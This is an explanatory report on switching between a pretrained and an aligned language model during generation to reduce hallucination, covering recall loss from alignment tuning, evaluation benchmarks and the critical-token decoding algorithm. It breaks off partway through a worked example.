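# Switching between a pretrained and an aligned language model during generation to reduce hallucination

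## What a pretrained and an aligned model are, and how text is generated

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT train one in two rounds. In the first, it learns to predict a very large collection of text, and the result is called a pretrained model. In the second, it learns to follow instructions and to answer in ways people like, and the result is called an aligned model. The second round makes the model usable, but it can also make it worse at producing facts it learned in the first. Since early 2024, several research groups have tried to recover those facts without retraining the assistant. They run the pretrained model beside the aligned one to generate a single answer, and a rule or a small trained program chooses which model supplies the next word or stretch of text.

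### From continuing text to answering questions

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model takes in everything so far, meaning the prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists. This is the prefix. From it the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The generating program picks one token, adds it to the prefix, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of single steps:

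P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. Most of what it can state about the world comes from this stage, because the later stages are small. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the company's later training used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

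The best-known method for those later stages comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on instructions, or instruction tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The resulting model still predicts the next token, but it completes questions with answers because it has seen many texts in which an answer follows a question.

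The team then trained InstructGPT on human preferences. The contractors ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would rank higher. Reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts then adjusted InstructGPT towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Instruction tuning teaches a model the form of an answer, while preference training teaches it which of the possible answers to choose, including how long and how polite to be and when to refuse.

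Newer pipelines keep this order with more data. Training for Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.2 million instruction-tuning examples and about 260,000 preference pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning. The preference pairs were used for direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. An aligned model is one that has gone through instruction tuning and, usually, some form of preference training.

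OpenAI asked GPT-3, a pretrained model, and InstructGPT, an aligned one, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests, such as to explain gravity, relativity or the big bang to a six-year-old. InstructGPT began its answer with "People went to the moon". GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction, because a request like this might well appear on a web page in a list of similar ones. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures of pretrained models, which include repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding background, and answering in a way people find unhelpful.

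The common remedy is a few-shot prompt, which puts several questions and their answers before the user's question so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses five such pairs for its pretrained models. The remedy is only partial. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71%.

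A pretrained model and its aligned version mostly agree on the next token. Lin and colleagues generated answers from aligned models with greedy decoding and checked how the pretrained model ranked each token given the same prefix. Over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were also the pretrained model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The large disagreements were mostly on stylistic words, such as "However" or "Thank", while the models usually agreed on words that carried knowledge. Either model can therefore continue the other's sentence coherently. Switching also leaves most tokens unchanged, so any gain in factual accuracy has to come from a small share of positions.

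### Greedy decoding and sampling

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate rule uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, if one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, T = 1 leaves them unchanged, T = 0.5 raises the first to about 0.99, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.75. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

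*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that text chosen for the highest overall probability tends to be generic, repetitive and awkward. Users also want variety, such as a different story each time they ask for one. Deployed models therefore sample by default.

The randomness of sampling can introduce factual errors. Suppose an answer contains five factual tokens, such as the parts of a name and a date, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 each time. Sampling at T = 1 gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and lowering T to 0.5 raises this to 94%. Greedy decoding always gets all five right because it picks the most probable token, which in this example is the correct one. When a wrong token is the most probable, greedy decoding makes the same mistake every time, while sampling occasionally picks the correct token.

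Researchers have tried to limit the randomness to places where it does little damage. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) hypothesizes that a random choice harms factual accuracy more when it comes late in a sentence, because fewer words can still make the sentence true. Its method samples only from the most probable tokens and shrinks that pool as the sentence goes on.

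How much sampling lowers accuracy in practice varies a good deal from model to model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 questions for four recent open models, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. Either these models put nearly all the probability on one answer, or random draws correct about as many answers as they make wrong. Losses can be larger at higher temperatures. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on a hard multiple-choice exam between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The 59% in the example therefore illustrates the mechanism but is a poor forecast for a current model at ordinary settings.

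### Three sources of a false answer

In this report, a hallucination is a false statement about the world that appears as fact in a model's output. Researchers also use the word for other problems, such as answers that contradict themselves or depart from a document the user supplied. Hallucinations in the narrower sense used here can arise in three ways.

The model may never have learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to estimate how often this happens. They gave each model the article text that precedes a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question inserted at that point. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed on 85% of the facts and the largest on 23%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed on 2 to 5%. Nearly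 every developer trains on Wikipedia, so models have probably stored a smaller share of the facts in more obscure material.

A model can also fail to produce a fact it has learned. Calderon and colleagues asked the same frontier models for each fact in four differently worded questions, two of which gave the second item and asked for the first. The models could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of the facts, but they recovered many of these when allowed to reason before answering. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found the same weakness in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the surrounding prompt. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, and even a prompt that only asked for factual, precise answers made 4% to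 12% wrong.

Jin and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B Chat, an aligned model from Meta, which artist married Jane Asher in 1981. It answered Paul McCartney, both with greedy decoding and with sampling. When the pretrained Llama 2 70B supplied the factual tokens, the answer became Gerald Scarfe, which is correct. The pretrained model contained the fact, and randomness cannot explain the chat model's error, since greedy decoding also produced it.

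The third source is sampling itself: the model ranks the right token first, and the random draw lands on another.

Switching to the pretrained model can help only with the second and the third. If the model didn't learn the fact in pretraining, switching can't supply it, and the remedy has to be an outside source or an admission of ignorance. Simhi and colleagues saw a similar divide with a much simpler remedy, adding an instruction to be factual. The instruction corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on facts the model had learned, and at most 3.2% where the model had never produced the answer.

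Not every failure to recall a fact comes from alignment. A pretrained model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored, and then switching to it doesn't help. Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after alignment, so their figures don't show how much of the gap a pretrained model could close. The aligned model can often avoid errors caused by sampling on its own by decoding greedily, so a fair test has to compare switching with the aligned model under both greedy decoding and sampling.

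### Two models, one partial answer, one router

The methods share a simple design. Both models hold the same partial answer, though the text in front of it may differ: a few-shot prompt for the pretrained model, the usual chat format for the aligned one. At each step a router decides which model supplies the next token. The program adds that token to both prefixes, and the loop repeats until the answer ends. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, who use the design to get more varied answers rather than truer ones, write the choice as

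P(next token) = w × P_pretrained(next token) + (1 − w) × P_aligned(next token),

where the router sets w to 1 or 0. They allow a switch only between words, since two models may split the same word into different tokens. A router can be a fixed rule, such as a threshold on how certain one model is, or a trained classifier that looks for names, dates and numbers, as in the method of Jin and colleagues. It can also decide once per segment instead of once per token. The price is the same everywhere: someone has to keep two models running, and each has to read what the other wrote.

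### What the benchmarks count

Two of the tests of factual accuracy are collections of questions with known answers. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts, and Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google. Aligned models tend to answer in full sentences, so Jin and colleagues score them by answer recall, which counts an output as correct if an accepted answer string appears anywhere in it.

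That rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the accepted ones. Kamalloo and Dziri (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked outputs by hand and found that more than half of the failures of string matching involved answers equivalent to an accepted one. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that string matching and human judges ranked the models differently. The rule also ignores everything around the matching string, so an output that names Gerald Scarfe but dates the 1981 wedding to 1995 scores as fully correct. A longer output also has more chances to contain the string.

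FActScore looks at the whole text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, prompt a model for biographies, break each one into short statements with a single piece of information, and check every statement against Wikipedia. The score of a biography is

number of supported statements ÷ number of all statements,

and the model's score is the average over the prompts it did not decline. ChatGPT scored 58% in their human evaluation and declined 14% of the prompts. The measure takes no account of how much a model leaves out. A biography with 9 true statements out of 10 scores 90%, while one with 21 out of 30 scores 70% and tells the reader more than twice as many true things. Declining the hard names raises the score too, so it needs the response rate beside it. Every statement weighs the same, a birth date as much as a remark that someone was admired, and a true statement missing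 from Wikipedia can count as unsupported.

Instruction-following needs other tests, such as AlpacaEval. A strong language model, such as GPT-4, acts as the judge and compares two answers to the same prompt, one from the system under test and one from a reference model. The score is how often the judge picks the tested system's answer. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a system could raise its score by writing longer answers, so a later version corrects for length. The correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length a model aimed for moved its corrected score between 23% and 29%. The judge also has no reference source to check answers against, so a fluent false answer can win.

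IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether a model followed instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents about 500 prompts built around 25 types of verifiable instruction, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning a keyword three times. The scoring is objective, but it doesn't cover tone, usefulness or factual accuracy, so a biography with every date wrong can pass if it is long enough. Some categories also barely distinguish between strong models. *Eureka* (2024) found that such models score close to 100% on the language of the response, though still below 80% on keywords and length.

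## Whether alignment training weakens factual recall

Switching to a pretrained model for factual tokens makes sense only if that model can produce facts its aligned version cannot. The pretrained version recalls much more in some model families, but the two are nearly equal in others, and some kinds of training after pretraining raise recall.

### The instruction tax

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) includes the most direct comparison. The "instruction tax" is the factual recall that a model loses through instruction tuning. Khalil and Mourad were entering LM-KBC 2026, a competition in which a model receives a subject and a relation, such as Albert Einstein and city of death, and has to list every correct answer. Entrants could use a model of up to 32 billion parameters, without search or further training, so the answers had to come from the model's own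 parameters. For nearly a fifth of the items, the correct response is an empty list, for example because the person is still alive.

Khalil and Mourad chose their model with a quick test they call a knowledge probe. They put each of about 100 questions with known answers in several wordings, such as "The area of X is" and "X covers an area of", and drew 8 to 12 samples. The voted score is the share of questions whose most frequent answer is correct. The ceiling score is the share with a correct answer in at least one sample, so no method of choosing among the samples can score higher. For land areas, a number counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value.

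They compared four pairs of pretrained and tuned models in this way. The tuned version answered once through its chat interface and once by completing an unfinished sentence, as the pretrained version did. The results for land areas were:

| Model | Pretrained, voted | Tuned with chat, voted | Tuned with completion, voted | Pretrained, ceiling | Tuned with chat, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
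| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Google's gemma-3-27b gave about a third fewer correct answers after tuning. The tuned model did no better with a completion prompt, so the chat format doesn't explain the loss. Size doesn't explain it either, because gemma-2-27b, from the previous generation, also has 27 billion parameters and its score fell by only 0.08. Khalil and Mourad attribute the difference to the particular tuning run.

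The small gaps could be due to chance, since a gap of 0.08 on 100 questions is only eight answers. Khalil and Mourad also used the same 100 questions to choose each model's best wording and to score it. This makes all the scores somewhat too high, especially for models whose results varied widely between wordings, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.29.

For the competition itself they used the pretrained gemma-3-27b. Each few-shot prompt ended with an unfinished line for the new subject. The system drew 64 to 256 samples and kept the answers that recurred often enough. If none did, it returned an empty list. The score for an item is

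F1 = 2T ÷ (|S| + |G|),

where S is the list the system returned, G is the correct list and T is the number of matches. A correct empty list scores 1, and a guess where no answer exists scores 0.

The system using the pretrained version scored 0.684 overall. The best system for the tuned version, which worked through the chat interface and had the model check each candidate answer, scored 0.568. The pretrained version scored higher on every relation, by 0.203 on land areas but by only 0.012 on the neighbours of a country. Tuning may do more damage to recall of obscure facts, since the gap was small for shared borders, which many texts describe.

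Part of the overall gap of 0.116 comes from the two systems rather than the two models. Khalil and Mourad therefore ran the completion system on the pretrained and aligned versions of all four models, changing only the weights. With the aligned weights, the score fell by 0.085 for each of the two Gemma 3 models, 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.000 for gemma-2-27b. They acknowledge that four families are too few to tell how widely the result applies. Jin and colleagues also compared the two versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models. A developer can measure the loss for a particular pair in advance, because the probe takes about one GPU-hour per model.

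### Missing answers and unchosen answers

A tuned model can score lower because a wrong answer more often comes first among its samples, or because the correct answer no longer appears among them at all. The ceiling helps to distinguish the two. In gemma-2-27b and Mistral-Nemo, the ceiling hardly moved. The correct answer still appeared among the samples but came first less often, so a better way of choosing among them could recover much of the loss. In the two Gemma 3 models, the ceiling fell by 0.26 and 0.37. The correct answer had disappeared from the samples on many questions, so no way of choosing among them would recover it. A second model can help most on those questions.

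An answer can be missing from the samples and still have some probability. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Khalil and Mourad write that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts it had learned, but their probe shows only that the model rarely produces them. In ten samples, an answer with probability 0.05 appears at least once about 40% of the time, and one with probability 0.01 about 10% of the time.

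Other evidence suggests that tuning leaves much of the stored knowledge in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after tuning. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. They then replaced the model's internal state at one point with its state for the true statement "The city of Paris is in France", and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the model draws on the fact.

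The maps for the pretrained and tuned Llama were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Copying states from the pretrained model into the tuned one almost always worked, so the tuned model could still use the older representations. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that tuning had added new ones. These results are limited evidence about recall because the models only had to judge statements, many of them about easy facts. A model that can still recognize where Paris is may no longer be able to recall the area of a lake.

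A model can also fail to recall a stored fact when the prompt is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on fictional countries and capitals. The first copy was initially trained on facts in five forms, including questions and short commands, while the second was trained on the same facts only as statements. Both were then trained on identical statements about a new set of capitals, and both completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the first copy answered correctly 97.7% of the time and the second almost never did.

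The second copy had still learned the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the successful wording, its accuracy on the failing prompt rose from 0 to 96.3%. Training it four times as long on the statements did not help. The facts were invented, and the model had 410 million parameters, far fewer than any in the competition. Still, the result shows why a failed question is weak evidence of a lost fact. Khalil and Mourad reduced the risk of mistaking one for the other by trying several wordings, though a wording they didn't try might have worked.

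Switching can help whether the aligned model has lost a fact or only fails to recall it, as long as the pretrained model produces the fact. The distinction matters much more for the alternatives, because a better prompt or further training may recover a fact the aligned model still has, without a second model.

### Agreement on most tokens

A token comparison by Lin and colleagues seems to be evidence against the view that alignment training weakens factual recall. They checked how a pretrained model ranks each token of an aligned model's answer, given the same prefix. They call a position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

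By this count, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The reported shifted share was 5 to 7% for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two from the Llama 2 family and one from Mistral. The words that shifted most often included stylistic words and parts of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In one example, the aligned model named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length, and most of these factual words were at unshifted positions.

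The two models' predictions also became more alike as an answer went on. Within about five tokens, the aligned model's choice ranked among the pretrained model's top five on average. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. To support this, they gave pretrained models a fixed prompt with three carefully written examples. On a test of helpfulness, factuality and four other qualities, the prompted models matched or surpassed Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

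These findings are compatible with a large loss of recall, because the two studies count different things. Lin and colleagues count every token equally, and few tokens carry facts. Suppose a 200-token biography contains ten tokens that determine whether its names and dates are right. If the two models disagreed only on those ten, they would still agree on 95% of positions, yet every fact could differ. Answers in the competition, by contrast, consist almost entirely of the fact.

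Marginal positions also matter for factual recall. If the aligned model writes 1986 where the pretrained model ranks 1987 first and 1986 second, Lin and colleagues count a near-agreement, but the two dates cannot both be right. Switching to the pretrained model with greedy decoding would change the token at every marginal and shifted position, which together make up 22.3% of all positions.

Comparing the models on a shared prefix also understates how much they disagree. Once the aligned model has written "Paul" as the name of Jane Asher's husband, the pretrained model will probably continue with "McCartney", even if it would have started with "Gerald". The wrong name then counts as a single disagreement followed by agreement. This is also a problem for switching, since the router has to switch to the pretrained model at the first token of the name.

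The method can show that a pretrained model would often write the same thing as the aligned one, but it does not check whether any token is true, so a separate test is needed to tell which model is right when they differ. The results may also depend on the choice of models. Lin and colleagues studied pairs from 2023, and the loss that Khalil and Mourad measured was large only in Gemma 3.

### How tuning can lower recall

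The best-studied cause is new factual information in the tuning data. Human contractors and other language models write the example answers, which may contain facts the pretrained model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained model from Google. They first asked the model each question using ten few-shot prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 samples from each. They counted a fact as unknown if the correct answer never appeared in these 170 attempts. They then trained the model on question-answer pairs with different proportions of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

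The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did, its accuracy on the test questions fell, and a simple formula described the result well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where accuracy is a percentage, and K and U are the numbers of known and unknown training examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole training set. Learning a set made up only of known facts would give about 44%, and learning one made up only of unknown facts about 29%. Practice with familiar facts seems to have helped the model to use what it had.

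The unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, because the model had learned few of them by then. But after 50 passes over a set made up only of unknown facts, accuracy was down to 25.8%. Even on facts that the pretrained model had always answered correctly with greedy decoding, accuracy had dropped from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%.

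In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so learning the question format did not cause the drop.

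To find out why new facts damage old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. Learning a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for a million facts about random identifiers, which the model learned just as fully. A general shortage of storage or a learned habit of answering without knowledge should have produced similar losses in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the damage to interference between similar names.

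They explain the interference with a simplified model of memory, in which each place has an internal representation that leads to its answer. When training adds a new fact, the score of any candidate answer for an old place changes by

η × a × ρ,

where η is the learning rate, a is how strongly the new fact favours that answer, and ρ is the overlap between the representations of the new and old places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece thus also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. The change for a random identifier is small because ρ is small. Milan's country is lost when the accumulated changes exceed the margin by which "Italy" used to lead, so facts the model was less sure of go first. Names with intermediate degrees of overlap fitted the prediction. Losses at 10,000 new facts rose in order of overlap, from 2.1 points through 3.8 and 7.2 to 10.3.

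Putting old facts back into the training data only partly prevents such damage, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Kaplan and colleagues had more success with two other methods. The first, self-distillation, trains the model on the new data but penalizes it when its probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. The second updates only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. This second method almost entirely prevents the model from learning new facts, which does no harm if the aim is only to teach it to follow instructions.

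They also tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, and measured both factual accuracy and the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the model won:

| Version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Accuracy on known facts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

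Ordinary tuning reduced recall by about 2.5 points, far less than the 15 in the controlled experiment, where half of the data was new. With either remedy, the tuned model recalled more than the pretrained one and followed instructions better, so instruction tuning doesn't have to reduce recall. However, this result comes from one small model and one dataset, and the pretrained version may have lost some points only because it was worse at answering questions.

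Khalil and Mourad did not test what caused the loss in Gemma 3, so whether new facts explain it is an open question. The other two teams studied supervised fine-tuning, but a released assistant has usually also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning, which may affect recall in other ways.

### Training and reasoning that raise recall

Reinforcement learning can improve recall if it rewards correct facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, without reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo 2 and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen 2.5. Supervised training on the same data helped much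 less and slightly lowered the Llama score.

Training mostly turned correct answers that the models had rarely sampled into their most likely answers, rather than teaching them new facts. Yang and colleagues measured pass@k, which is how often at least one of k samples is correct. For a fixed k, it resembles Khalil and Mourad's ceiling. After training, one or two samples often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but the original model could usually find the same facts with 256 samples. The trained models also correctly answered 6 to 13% of the questions for which 128 earlier samples had contained no correct answer, so some facts that look missing from a tuned model are recoverable. Training brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions on which the models rarely found the answer.

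Reasoning before answering also helps recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with and without reasoning. It scored 45.2% on TriviaQA without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions raised the score with reasoning to 70.0%, and the score on Natural Questions, which were not used in training, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. Under a stricter rule requiring an exact match, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Much of that larger gain probably came from shorter, better-formatted answers, so the more lenient score is a better guide to recall.

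Reasoning helps most with facts the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models trained to reason recover 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the questions required several steps of logic. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) offer two explanations in *Thinking to Recall*. Extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, even if the tokens carry no information. When the team replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on simple questions about people and places was 55.4%, compared with 45.7% with reasoning turned off. The model also recalls related facts as it reasons, which makes the answer easier to find. But if it invents one of these facts, its final answer is more likely to be false.

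None of these studies of reinforcement learning and reasoning included the pretrained versions of their models, so the improved models may have only regained the recall they lost in alignment, or they may now recall more than the pretrained ones. Either way, they are a serious alternative to switching. The extra training lengthened GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning from 94 to 107 tokens on average, a modest burden compared with keeping a second large model in memory.

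## How the critical-token method works

In the critical-token method, the aligned model writes most of an answer and the pretrained model supplies the critical tokens, which carry facts. Jin and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab published it in February 2024. Neither model needs further training, but the method adds a third model, a classifier that predicts which tokens are critical during generation.

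### What makes a token critical

A few tokens can decide how a whole text is classified. Removing two swear words can make a profane sentence acceptable, and changing one digit can make a true answer false. Jin and colleagues call a token critical if random variation at that position is undesirable and could make the answer less factual. Typical examples are names of people and places, dates, numbers, and short phrases that describe facts, natural phenomena or laws. These tokens have to appear almost exactly to be correct. For example, an answer can say that a mountain is "located" or "situated" in Nepal, but it has little room to vary the mountain's height.

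Whether a token is critical depends on the kind of information it carries, not on whether that information is true. In "She married Paul McCartney", written about Jane Asher, the name is critical even though the claim is false. The classifier therefore only has to find the places where a fact belongs, which is much easier than judging whether the fact is correct.

This also makes the training data easy to produce, because nobody has to check whether the answers are true. Labeling data for a detector of false tokens is much harder. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors for fabricated names, dates and citations, and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each item by web search. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test on passages with planted errors, the procedure caught 81% of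 the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Critical-token labels avoid this kind of labeling error, but a router that uses them will also replace names the aligned model had right.

Jin and colleagues describe their definition as narrow and practical. It suits questions whose answer is a name or a number. In other false statements, the names are correct but the relation between them is wrong, as in "Napoleon won at Waterloo". A classifier that looks for names and numbers would probably leave "won" to the aligned model.

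### The training data and the classifier

Jin and colleagues produced the training data with Llama 2 70B Chat. They gave the model a Wikipedia article and had it write five factual questions about the article, answer each one, and then list the critical parts of each answer. A program located these parts in the answer and labelled every token "Yes" or "No".

This produced 131,180 training examples and another 7,287 for validation and testing. About 3 million labels, or 11% of the total, were "Yes", so an average question and answer had roughly 200 tokens, about 20 of them critical. Jin and colleagues expected the data to work for other models that split text into similar tokens, because names and numbers look much the same whichever model writes them.

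They then trained Llama 2 13B to output "Yes" or "No" after reading a question and an unfinished answer. Training minimizes

L = −Σ log p(labelₙ | prefixₙ),

where the sum runs over all labelled positions. A position adds little if the classifier gave the correct label a high probability, and a lot if it gave it a low one: 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 at 0.1.

Jin and colleagues compared a version that predicts whether the next token will be critical, before any model has proposed it, with one that judges a token the aligned model has just proposed. They tested both on all tokens and on a subset covering the start of critical spans, where the label changes from "No" to "Yes". The F1 score combines the share of "Yes" answers that are right with the share of critical tokens found.

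| What the classifier judges | Accuracy, all tokens | F1, all tokens | Accuracy, span starts | F1, span starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next token, not yet proposed | 81.4% | 78.2% | 76.1% | 70.2% |
| The token just proposed | 83.1% | 80.4% | 82.5% | 79.3% |

Judging a token after the aligned model proposed it worked better everywhere than judging the next token in advance, and the difference was largest at the start of a span. Jin and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the next-token version has to predict what the aligned model will write, while the other version is given the token. After "Jane Asher married", the next token could be "Gerald", "in" or "the", and with sampling the choice is partly random. Inside a name, the two versions have almost the same information because a surname usually follows a first name. The start of a span matters most for the method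 because the first token of a name largely determines the rest.

The scores are hard to translate into performance in use. If 11% of the test tokens were critical, a classifier that always answered "No" would be 89% accurate, which is better than either version. The test set must therefore have had a different mix. The share of tokens that a classifier correctly labelled "Yes", C, follows from its F1 and its error rate E:

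C = F1 × E ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)).

For the version that performs better on all tokens, C is about 35%, so between 35% and 51% of the test tokens were critical. Jin and colleagues do not explain why this share differs from the share in the training data.

The span-start subset also contains "No" tokens, so 82.5% is not the share of starts that the classifier found. The same formula gives C = 33% for the version that judges the proposed token and 28% for the other. If both were tested on the same tokens, the better version found about 19% more of the starts. It found at least two thirds of them, but the exact share can't be calculated from these figures. The test set's labels also come from Llama 2 70B Chat, so all these scores measure agreement with that model.

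### From a weighted average to a switch

Jin and colleagues present the method as a special case of what they call the Collaborative Decoding Strategy, or CDS. Several models each compute probabilities for the next token, and the program adds them up with weights:

P(next token) = λ₁ × P₁(next token) + λ₂ × P₂(next token) + … ,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the models' probabilities and the weights λ sum to one. A decoding rule, such as sampling or greedy decoding, then picks a token from the combined probabilities. The weights and the rule can both change from one token to the next.

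The proposed version, Model CDS, gives one of its two models a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. Weights between 0 and 1 would blend the two models' probabilities. The program samples from the aligned model when the classifier outputs "No" and decodes greedily from the pretrained model when it outputs "Yes". Switching both the model and the decoding method addresses both failed recall and unlucky sampling.

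### The algorithm step by step

The three models work on the same partial answer, but each has different text in front of it. The aligned model's prefix contains the system prompt, any earlier conversation and the user's question, in the chat format from its training. The pretrained model's prefix starts with a few-shot prompt. The classifier's prefix has the form used in its training, "Question: … Answer: …". Generation then repeats four steps:

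1. The aligned model samples a token. If this is a stop token, such as the marker for the end of a text, the answer ends.
2. The program adds the token provisionally to the classifier's prefix, and the classifier outputs "Yes" or "No".
3. If the output is "No", the program keeps the token. If it is "Yes", the program discards the token and takes the pretrained model's most probable token for the same position.
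4. The program adds the chosen token to all three prefixes. If it is a stop token from the pretrained model, the answer ends. Otherwise the loop returns to step 1.

Raising the temperature changes only the aligned model's choices, because the pretrained model always decodes greedily. The wording of an answer can therefore vary while the names and dates stay more stable, though different wording can still lead the pretrained model to a different fact.

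The classifier makes a new decision at every token. Language models often split an unusual surname into several tokens, so the classifier must answer "Yes" for each one if the pretrained model is to write the whole name. The loop never changes an earlier token.

Suppose a user asks whom Jane Asher married in 1981. The table shows one possible run, with invented probabilities and each name treated as a single token.

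| Step | Aligned model's sampled token | Classifier | Pretrained model's top token | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She (0.60) | No | – | She |
| 2 | married (0.85) | No | – | married |
| 3 | Paul (0.55) | Yes | Gerald (0.50) | Gerald |
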